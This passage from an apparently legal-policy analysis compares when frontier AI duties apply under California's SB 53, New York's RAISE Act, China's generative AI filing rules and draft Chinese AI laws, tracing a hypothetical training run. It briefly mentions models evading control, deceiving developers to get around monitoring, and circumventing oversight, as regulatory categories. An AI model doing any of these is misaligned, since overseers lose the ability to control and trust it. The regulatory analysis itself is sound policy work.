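A newcomer has no duties under SB 53 until it starts training on day 0 of the hypothetical run, which makes it a "frontier developer".

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition: a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars but had very little revenue could therefore train the largest model in the world without falling into this group.

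A smaller frontier developer must still publish a short report at release, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the Attorney General could not seek it against a smaller one that failed to publish the report.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition includes risks from developing, storing, and releasing a model.

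### A framework with no deadline

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a safety protocol for all its frontier models. SB 1047 required its protocol before training began, but SB 53 doesn't tie the framework to any stage of a run. A newcomer with enough revenue therefore needs a framework on day 0, when it becomes a large frontier developer, with no extra time to write one. The company might argue for day 50 instead, because the framework has to cover its "frontier models", which the law defines as models whose training has already used more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained such a model before should already have a framework on day −120, and may not need to write anything new for this run.

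The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Several concern the period before release, including

- how the company defines and tests for dangerous levels of capability;
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
- how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- how it manages risks from internal use, such as a model circumventing oversight.

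None of the ten is about whether to start or stop a training run. The law also sets no standard for the answers. According to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis, developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

A company must still follow the framework it publishes, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, even if nobody is harmed. The Attorney General could sue the hypothetical developer, for example, if it promised to test its model for knowledge of biological weapons every two weeks during training and skipped the test on day 28. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for the same training run would have been about $28 million, but the state could have collected it only after harm or an imminent threat.

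A company can reduce its legal exposure by promising little or by changing its promises later. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, which doesn't need any official's approval. The hypothetical developer could drop its fortnightly tests on day 40 and wait until day 70 to tell the public, by which point training would have used 1.4×10^26 FLOP.

### Internal use, incidents and release

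Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The invented developer's staff start using the model on day 110. If the three months run from then, the summary is due on about day 200, the day of release. A company that already reports on earlier models might have to send one sooner, but it can choose another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the office. A company that has made no assessment would probably be breaking its own framework, which has to describe how it assesses this risk, even though the word "any" might seem to let it send nothing.

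The California Assembly's analysis describes these summaries as particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before release, and the public reports cover only released models. Lawmakers still weakened the duty. The July 2025 version described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) would have required companies to publish the assessments rather than summaries, on a schedule stated in days. The enacted law requires confidential summaries, which are exempt from public records requests, and gives the office no power to stop the internal use of a model whose summary is alarming.

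Incident reports could come earlier. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. If the developer discovered such behaviour on day 60, its report would be due on day 75. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied the entire model on day 60 and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it to California. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

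SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the Attorney General that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. This protection applies from the start of a training run. As under SB 1047, these employees are the state's most likely source of information about a dangerous run, because the law doesn't require the company to announce one.

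The main public document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it makes a model available to outsiders. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Giving evaluators early access does not count as deployment, so they can start work months before release without triggering the reporting requirement. The July version also required a company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to explain its reasoning. The enacted text omits that requirement and doesn't prohibit such a release.

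### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on the computation for such models. Before deploying a model, a company had to

- write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and send it to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division;
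- record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, as and when reasonably possible;
- put appropriate safeguards in place.

The company could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, as well as penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

None of these duties applied before training, but they applied well before release because "deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training or developing that model, for evaluation, or for legal compliance. The hypothetical developer would have had to meet them by day 110. So the bill kept roughly the second stage of SB 1047's duties and left out the first. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if training them cost more than $5 million. Such models would usually fall below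 California's compute threshold.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was fair for terms such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk", which leave a company unsure how much it must do. But the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed these duties instead of defining them more precisely.

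In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) called the RAISE Act a better model for federal policy than SB 53 because it required reasonable protections and gave the public recourse against companies that failed to provide them. Four months later, New York's law no longer had those provisions, so the argument no longer applied to it.

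The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as S. 8828, adopts California's definitions, framework and transparency report. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party, so the main report moves from day 110 to day 200. New York remains stricter on some points. The framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", incident reports are due within 72 hours, and a company must send its internal-use summaries every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act drops the power to seek an injunction and has no equivalent of California's protection for employees.

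### New York's disclosure statement

One addition, section 1428, prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. At first reading, this looks like a condition on training. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

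In practice, this works as a notification. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The section does not require a training run's planned size, dates or safety measures, and it does not expressly allow the office to reject a complete statement. A company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model is transferred to a new owner or the information changes materially, so a developer that has already filed does not have to file again just because it is about to train another model.

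The penalty for having no statement is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of costs. Over the hypothetical run's 100 days of training, the daily penalty would total $100,000, compared with an estimated $278 million for computation.

The office could try to make the section more useful as an early warning by asking about planned training runs. It decides what information the statement must contain, and it may write rules for additional reporting that would promote safety and transparency. A company might object that the legislature meant the statement to identify developers, not to track their projects, but the power to require additional reports is broad enough to make the attempt plausible.

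The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no separate date for registration, so a large frontier developer must have its statement on file from that day.

The table shows the first duty under each text, assuming the law is in force and the developer has more than $500 million in revenue.

| Text | Developer that has trained a frontier model before | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework, already due before day −120 | Framework, day 0 |
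| RAISE Act as passed | Protocol, test records and safeguards for the new model, by day 110 | The same, by day 110 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Framework and disclosure statement, already due before day −120 if its models are in New York | Both on day 0, if it trains in New York |

A newcomer that trains outside New York would have to give the state its statement on day 110 if staff in New York use the model, or on day 200 if the model first reaches the state at release. The newcomer's day 0 dates also assume that an unfinished model counts as a "frontier model", which the newcomer may dispute until the run passes 10^26 operations on day 50.

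### Audits in Illinois and California

California and New York both considered requiring third-party audits of whether companies keep their promises, but neither state's final law included the requirement. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. New York's RAISE bill also originally included third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

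Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. These aren't timed to training runs, so their value as an early check depends on when they happen to fall. An auditor who arrived on day 30 could find that a developer had neglected its security while there was still time to correct it. If the auditor arrived on day 150, the run would be over and staff would have been using the model for 40 days.

Newsom signed two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Those versions would have made outside checks easier to obtain and trust, but would not have required a developer to pass one before training.

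### What remains of SB 1047's duties before training

| What SB 1047 required by day 0 | What SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require |
|---|---|
| Protection against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification | A published description of how the company secures unreleased weights |
| The ability to carry out a full shutdown | Nothing |
| A protocol stating when the company would shut the model down | A framework describing how it responds to critical safety incidents |
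| A procedure for testing whether the model poses an unreasonable risk | A description of how it sets and assesses its own capability thresholds |
| Senior staff responsible for compliance | A description of internal governance practices |
| Protections meant to satisfy a duty of reasonable care | A description of how it applies safeguards, with no general duty of care |

Of SB 1047's duties, the shutdown duty was dropped most completely. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, and noted that SB 53 would not require them to keep that ability. SB 53 as enacted does not require even the disclosure. ZwillGen, another law firm, lists safety requirements before training among the stricter parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 leaves out.

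Legislators gave several reasons for the lighter approach. The committee presented SB 53 as carrying out the working group's recommendations, which stressed transparency. It also quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on the "evidence dilemma" that measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. In the law's findings, the legislature added that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough, and that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

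Politics also shaped the new bill. The California Assembly's September analysis attributes many late changes to "opposition concerns". They include the removal of audits, the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, the loss of whistleblower protection for contractors and the confidentiality of internal-use assessments. Anthropic had objected to the state prescribing the contents of protocols in SB 1047, but it supported the new bill.

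These reasons explain why California lets companies choose the contents of their frameworks, but they do much less to explain the change in timing. Uncertainty about which safeguards work is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but a company can publish its own plan as easily before training as afterwards. A deadline before the run would also have added little work for developers that already had a framework. Neither of the committee's analyses appears to contain a separate argument against duties before training. The September analysis says that the law gives some scrutiny of the whole process "from initial training". This overstates the scrutiny, because a company can train a model from start to finish without sending the state any document about that run, provided that no reportable incident occurs.

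### Federal law

No federal statute appears to have overridden these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself could not repeal a state law.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting. New York offers the same option, but companies that use it must send the state copies of their federal reports. SB 53 also overrides any local rule adopted in California since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

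## Filing before public release: China's rules for generative AI

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public normally has to submit it for testing and wait for a filing number. In California, New York and the EU, a developer can release a model without waiting for a regulator's response. Whether China's rules apply depends on who will use a service and whether it could influence public opinion. The rules have no compute threshold, so they cover small models as well as large ones.

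### The Interim Measures of 2023

The main rules are in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023.

Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such services to the public there. The exemption covers the invented developer's whole training run and the internal use that begins on day 110. However dangerous the model is, the Measures don't apply unless the developer offers it to the public in mainland China.

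Under Article 17, the provider of a service that has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise society must carry out a security assessment under national rules and file its algorithm under the CAC's earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms. The Measures do not define these services. A general chatbot probably qualifies, while a tool that only removes the background from product photographs might not.

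The first draft, from April 2023, covered everything from development to the provision of services, according to *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025), a Japanese study of how China balances regulation and innovation. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) reports that the draft also gave providers three months to fine-tune a model after discovering unlawful content. After a public consultation, regulators limited the rules to services for the public and dropped the three-month deadline. The final Article 14 still requires providers to correct such a model, for example by training it further.

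### One provider's application

A provider faces two procedures, which a guide from Guangzhou city's industry bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, calls "algorithm filing" and "large-model filing". For algorithm filing, the company completes an online form and uploads a self-assessment, a signed commitment and a description of the algorithm for publication. Large-model filing is more demanding because officials test the model itself.

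For large-model filing, the company first contacts the CAC's provincial office and obtains a form. It then assesses its own model and assembles the documents, which include

- the security assessment report;
- information about the training data and how the model works;
- the rules that its staff followed when labelling data;
- the keywords that it blocks and the questions that it used to test the model;
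- the user agreement and privacy policy;
- test accounts for the reviewers, some with the company's content filters switched on and some with them off.

The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the model or the documents based on the office's comments and resubmits. If the model passes, the office sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and conducts its own technical review. The company receives a filing number if it passes this stage and has to start a new filing if it fails.

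Neither the Measures nor the Guangzhou guide sets a deadline for deciding on a large-model filing. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing had cut the average there to two months by giving applicants one-to-one guidance, and that 216 models from the city had completed filing by February. Some filings may take longer than the average, and other provinces may be slower.

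The calendar below assumes that the invented developer plans to release its model to the Chinese public on day 200 and that its application takes about 60 days, the average in Beijing.

| Day | What the developer does | What the filing process tells officials |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Checks its data sources and keeps records | Nothing |
| 0 to 100 | Trains the model | Nothing |
| 100 to 140 | Fine-tunes and tests the model, requests the form and prepares the documents | That an application is coming |
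| 110 | Begins internal use | Nothing more |
| 140 | Submits the documents and test accounts | How the developer trained the model and how it behaves |
| 200 | Receives its number and opens the service | |

Officials first see the model 40 days after the training run ends, when the developer's staff have already been using it for 30 days. If the national office rejected it on day 200, a second filing at the same pace would delay release until day 260. The developer could still use the model internally during that time, because the rules block only public release.

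### What the national standard tests

The detailed tests are in a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is intended to support filing and registration. It lists 31 types of risk in training data and outputs. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover violations of other people's rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

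Before collecting data, the provider must sample each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, it samples the data again and applies the same limit. It must then filter all the data before training.

To assess the filtering, the standard suggests that people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each kind of data, such as text or images. At least 96% must pass. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data, of which 98% must pass. The accuracy of a 4,000-item sample hardly depends on the size of the collection. If 4% of the items in a collection are bad, the share of bad items in a random sample will be between about 3.4% and 4.6% in 19 cases out of 20. The 4% limit could allow a lot of bad text. If all items were the same length, 4% of the 33 trillion tokens in the invented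 run would be about 1.3 trillion.

To test outputs, the provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks about core values and discrimination and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second group has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics.

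The list of 31 risks does not mention help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's escape from human control, which SB 53 and the EU's safety rules mainly address. A reviewer might treat some of these as threats to national security. But a model that could teach someone to culture a dangerous virus might well pass if the question bank contained nothing about viruses. A filing number is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in the sense American and European legislators mean.

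Experts have disagreed about how binding these tests are. Zou and Zhang call a 2024 forerunner of the standard mandatory. Jia writes in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy note on algorithm assessments, that it was not mandatory but gave regulators an important reference for judging a service. The current standard has the prefix "GB/T", which marks recommended national standards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that a company that follows a recommended standard can benefit from a presumption that it complies with the law. An applicant could in theory use other tests, but it would have to persuade reviewers who can check its application against this standard. In its introduction, CSET doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies and the speed at which they update their models.

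### How a rule about release affects training

The Measures impose duties on training even though they exempt development. Article 7, which expressly covers pre-training, requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and improve the quality of the data. But the Measures define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service. A laboratory that trains a model on unlawful data and never offers a service probably would not break Article 7, though it might break privacy or copyright law.

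A developer that does intend to serve the public has a strong commercial reason to follow these rules from the start. If a reviewer asks on day 150 for collection records that the developer never kept, the developer can't reliably reconstruct them. If the reviewer finds too much prohibited material in the data, deleting it from the files won't remove what the model has learned from it. Fine-tuning may correct the model's behaviour, but in the worst case the developer would have to repeat the whole training run.

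The output test also affects the model's weights. The standard applies the 90% pass rate to the model's raw output, so a keyword filter between the model and the user can't improve the score. Test accounts without filters let reviewers see what a filter would change. The developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers, and under the standard, providers are to treat output safety as one of the main measures of quality during training.

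This influence is limited to developers that want access to the Chinese public and to subjects that the reviewers examine. It also gives officials no opportunity to stop a training run. Article 19 lets them demand explanations of the source, size and type of a service's training data, but that power covers generative AI services, so it doesn't obviously extend to a model still in training.

### Registration and the number of filed services

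A company that builds its service on someone else's filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration. For example, a travel agency whose chatbot sends customers' questions to a filed model does not have to submit a security assessment report, though it still has to submit other documents and test accounts. The local CAC office registers the service and issues a "launch number". The heavier review therefore falls mainly on the company that supplies the model.

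The latest official count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The total was 117 in March 2024, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 were filed during 2025. The CAC accepted 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

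According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), these totals equal neither the number of models developed in China nor the number of companies in the sector. They also leave out models that companies use only internally. The CAC's notice doesn't give the number of failed or withdrawn applications, so a high total could mean that the tests are easy or that companies prepare for them carefully.

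### Is it a filing or a licence?

*行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (Wang Youhai, 2023), a general study of administrative filing, holds that a duty to file does not prohibit the activity itself. Wang argues that "filing-style licensing", in which an authority uses a filing procedure as if it were a permit, infringes businesses' rights.

The weaker reading has more support in the texts than in practice. Article 17 does not expressly require a provider to complete its filing before opening the service. It refers to the regulation on recommendation algorithms, which gives a provider ten working days *after* starting the service to file its algorithm. On those words alone, a developer could open its service on day 200 and file about two weeks later.

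By contrast, the Guangzhou guide describes large-model filing as a filing for going online, and officials can reject an applicant because of how its model behaves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also say that providers must register with the CAC before they offer a service. The obligation to wait seems to come more from the security assessment and how officials administer it than from any explicit sentence in the Measures.

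The distinction between a filing and a permit matters because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let a ministry-level body create a new permit by itself, and the Measures are ministry-level rules. Article 23 of the Measures reflects this distinction by requiring providers to obtain a permit where a law or a State Council regulation calls for one. If large-model filing were legally a permit, the CAC's authority to create it would be open to question.

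Chinese scholars disagree about what a filing legally is. Wang Youhai considers it an administrative act that doesn't fit the usual categories. Liu (2025), writing about recommendation algorithms in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, wants the law to treat it as a "factual" act, in which the authority records information without deciding anyone's rights. On that view, it would be hard to justify keeping a service closed because its filing was incomplete. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a 2025 article on generative AI, proposes that the authority's duties be to receive documents, review the procedure and tell applicants clearly what to correct. These scholars discuss algorithm filing, but their criticisms apply more strongly to large-model filing, in which officials test the product.

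Large-model filing is therefore approval in practice, because the provider applies, an official judges the substance, and the service cannot launch without a positive answer. This approval is for release, whereas some of the Chinese scholars' draft laws in the next section would require approval for training. Calling the process "filing" may even leave applicants worse off, because the Administrative Licensing Law sets deadlines for ordinary permits and requires authorities to give reasons for a refusal.

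If a provider releases a service without filing and no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets officials warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the breach. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other bodies take technical measures, which can include blocking it. The CAC also requires applications already online to display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, so a missing number is easy to notice.

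App stores can also enforce the rules, and a store might remove a small developer's product without the CAC ever contacting the developer. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, report that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. The store told their developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China, and cited the existing rules on synthetic content.

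### What changed in 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) describes the law's new AI provision as intended to promote safety and development. The provision sets goals for the state, such as supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring. It doesn't require developers to notify anyone of a training run or obtain a permit.

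In April, the CAC and four other departments announced interim measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and relationships, which took effect in July. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), the measures require safety management throughout a service's life, including deployment, operation, upgrade and termination, and bar providers from giving users' interaction data to third parties. Because these duties apply to services, they add to what a provider must do around release and afterwards. By the end of October, at least one such service had completed the ordinary filing procedure and was listed in the national register.

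A separate control applies when a developer sends a model abroad. This matters because a company that only publishes its weights for download could argue that it offers no service to the Chinese public. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registrations in October to publish models openly and license them overseas. MiniMax said its registration with the commerce ministry covered some unreleased models. A week earlier, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, though the ministry said that most AI technology would remain exportable. Like the filing rules, these controls can delay a model's distribution but do not require permission to train it.

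### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly asked for approval at the same stage, but without China's testing procedure. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before making unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models available to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report on their compliance within 15 days. The advisory did not specify how to apply, what tests a model had to pass or how long a decision would take. A minister soon said that it was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement. Neither version required developers to notify the government before training.

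## Licensing research and development from a negative list: Chinese scholars' draft AI laws

China's filing rules let officials block a model's public release but not its training. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars, who disagree about whether officials should be able to block training, have drafted national AI laws, though neither draft is an official bill. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, from a team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, would require a permit before anyone develops an AI product on a published "negative list". The other draft, from a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, contains no general permit requirement of this kind.

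### Where the negative list comes from

A negative list names the activities that the state forbids or requires a permit for, and leaves everything else open. The Chinese government introduced one for foreign investors in Shanghai's free-trade zone in 2013. Foreign investors had routinely needed approval before then, but inside the zone they needed it only for the listed sectors and could otherwise file their plans. In 2018, the government adopted a nationwide list for market access that also covers Chinese companies. Both lists were meant to reduce the number of approvals.

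The Model Law borrows the combination of permits for listed activities and filing for the rest. But developers in China don't currently need a permit to train a model, so a negative list would add an approval at that stage rather than remove one. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, wrote that the drafters explained the list as a way to balance safety and development, with safety as the bottom line. He was commenting in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a collection of expert responses to the first version.

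### Who would write the list

The CASS team released version 1.0 in August 2023, and DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) gives it in Chinese and English. Article 12 would make a new National AI Office the main authority for AI. Provinces and large cities would have their own AI departments, but only the national office could grant permits.

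Under Article 23, the national authority would lead the writing of the list and update it periodically. It would consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm someone could do to national security, the public interest, economic order, or the rights of individuals and organisations by attacking, tampering with, destroying, or illegally obtaining or using the AI.

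China's Data Security Law classifies data with a very similar test, which suits data better than AI. A model that helps a criminal make a weapon probably meets the test, because the criminal is using the model illegally. The test less clearly covers a model that evades its developer's control without outside help, although Article 4 of the draft makes continuous human control a principle of the whole law.

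The draft contains no compute threshold and no examples of listed products, so the hypothetical developer could not tell from the text whether its run needs a permit and would have to wait for the list. Article 73 requires the authority to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. After revising the list, the authority only has to publish the new version promptly, and the draft has no transition period. If the authority added large general-purpose models to the list on day 50 of the run, it would be unclear whether the developer could finish training.

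### Why development needs a permit as well as release

Article 24 requires a permit before "research and development or provision" of a listed product or service. Under Article 71, a provider offers AI commercially or to the public, while research and development includes designing algorithms, labelling training data, and training, optimising and testing models. If only providers needed permits, a company could train a listed model and use it internally without applying.

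This wording also moves the duty to well before training starts, because a developer designs its model before training it. The start date of training would matter less than it does in the American and EU texts, but developers and officials could dispute when research on a listed product starts. The draft has no exemption for scientific research. A scientist with no product in mind could argue that the list covers only products and services, but that argument would be weak for a company that sells access to its earlier models.

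### What an applicant must show

Under Article 25, an applicant must have

- legal personality under Chinese law, and a Chinese citizen in charge;
- specialist staff for quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance;
- working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review;
- technical measures that keep the AI safe and controllable;
- an emergency plan suited to the risks;
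- suitable premises, facilities and funding.

These conditions mostly concern the organisation, so the authority can judge them before a model exists, which suits a permit issued before training. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, and the article does not describe any model capability or test result that would require the authority to refuse a permit.

Article 26 lists the documents to submit, including a safety assessment report and a summary of logs from the applicant's technical safeguards. A laboratory that needs approval before starting its research has no model to assess yet. It could assess its plans or submit records from an earlier model, but a newcomer might have no logs. The California Chamber of Commerce raised much the same problem about the exemption in SB 1047. The drafters seem to have used the same list of documents for development and release, though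 it suits release better.

The nationality conditions would cause problems for foreign developers because Article 2 extends the law to activities abroad that may affect China's national security, public interest or citizens' rights. Under a literal reading, an American company training a listed model in Texas might need a Chinese permit, and it could apply only through a Chinese entity headed by a Chinese citizen. China would have little means of enforcing this unless the company wanted to do business there.

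### Deadlines, changes and penalties

The authority has 10 working days for a preliminary review of the documents and can ask for corrections. It must grant or refuse the permit within 45 days of accepting the application, and can extend this once by 10 days. In the Chinese text, the preliminary review period also runs from acceptance, so a complete application should have an answer within 55 days. The authority must give written reasons for a refusal. Under the draft, an application isn't automatically approved if the authority misses the deadline.

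A permit states its duration and scope. Under Article 29, the holder must apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new kinds of user change the risks. For example, a developer might decide after pre-training to add far more reinforcement learning than it had planned. If the change took the work outside the permit's scope, the developer would have to wait up to 55 days for a new decision. The rule addresses a weakness of approval before training, which is based on a plan that may change. But technical improvements happen constantly in AI research, and the draft does not specify how large a change in risk has to be to require a new application.

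The authority could also intervene during a training run. It may suspend a permit after a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties, and revoke it if the holder doesn't correct the problem or has another incident. Article 54 lets officials who discover a significant risk summon any developer, with or without a permit, and order it to suspend work they believe may cause harm. Under Article 52, research that may affect national security must pass a separate security review, whose result is final, so a developer could be refused even if its product isn't on the list.

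Article 63 penalises developing a listed product without a permit, or beyond the permit's scope, with an order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. The article sets no fixed alternative amount, so a new laboratory with no revenue would owe nothing, and the order to stop would be the only real sanction against it. Article 63 also cites the wrong provision. It penalises violations of Article 32, which lets people ask the authority questions about listed AI, but the duty to hold a permit is in Article 24. A legislature would presumably correct this.

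### What unlisted developers would owe

For unlisted products, Article 44 requires only the provider to file, within 10 working days *after* it starts offering the service. The filing includes contact details, the type of algorithm and a safety self-assessment. If the documents are complete, the authority must record them and issue a number within 30 working days. These articles give the authority no power to reject a complete filing because of how the model behaves, so filing would not amount to approval.

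That is lighter than the large-model filing that chatbots now go through. But Article 39 requires safety evaluations "in accordance with relevant national regulations", so the existing assessment could still be required under that clause. The draft does not specify whether the new filing would replace the old one.

Developers don't have to file anything if their AI is not on the negative list and they aren't providers. They must still have a system for managing risks in design, data collection, training and testing, and must test the AI for security before it is used or put on the market.

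Developers of foundation models, a term the draft does not define, have further duties under Article 43, whether or not their models are on the list. They must set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development, and publish a social responsibility report every year. They must also stop serving customers who seriously break the law. The body could be a useful check during training, since its members would see the work as it happened, but the article does not give it the power to stop a run.

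### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

The team published version 1.1 in September 2023 and a larger revision the following spring. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) keeps the negative-list system of licensing and registration. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

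The University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* describes the changes. The factors for deciding what goes on the negative list now include social stability and environmental protection. Article 72 lets a developer challenge a licensing decision or penalty through administrative review or in court. Other people with a direct interest can do the same, for example to demand stricter supervision. This clause might let a company's critics try to delay a training permit by suing, as neighbours in many countries can with a factory permit.

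Version 2.0 also tries to help open-source developers, who publish their work for others to use and modify. The measures the drafters listed are

- encouragement for governments and state-owned companies to buy open-source AI that meets national standards (Article 21);
- special tax incentives (Article 22);
- compliance guidelines written for open-source developers (Article 59);
- reduced liability for damage (Article 71).

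Under the last of these measures, the supplier of a code module would not be liable if it had clearly disclosed the module's functions and security risks. The supplier of a complete AI system could reduce or escape liability by proving that its governance and safety practices were strict enough. None of the four measures exempts a developer from needing a permit. A university group that wanted to train and publish a listed model would apparently have to apply for one, as a company would, although it might pay less tax and face fewer lawsuits afterwards.

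In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, issued on 28 June 2025, Zhou, Cao and colleagues kept the negative list from the previous version. They added support for small and medium-sized companies through tax incentives, third-party evaluation and open-source incentives, and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. They also added whistleblower protection, which could help enforce a permit for development.

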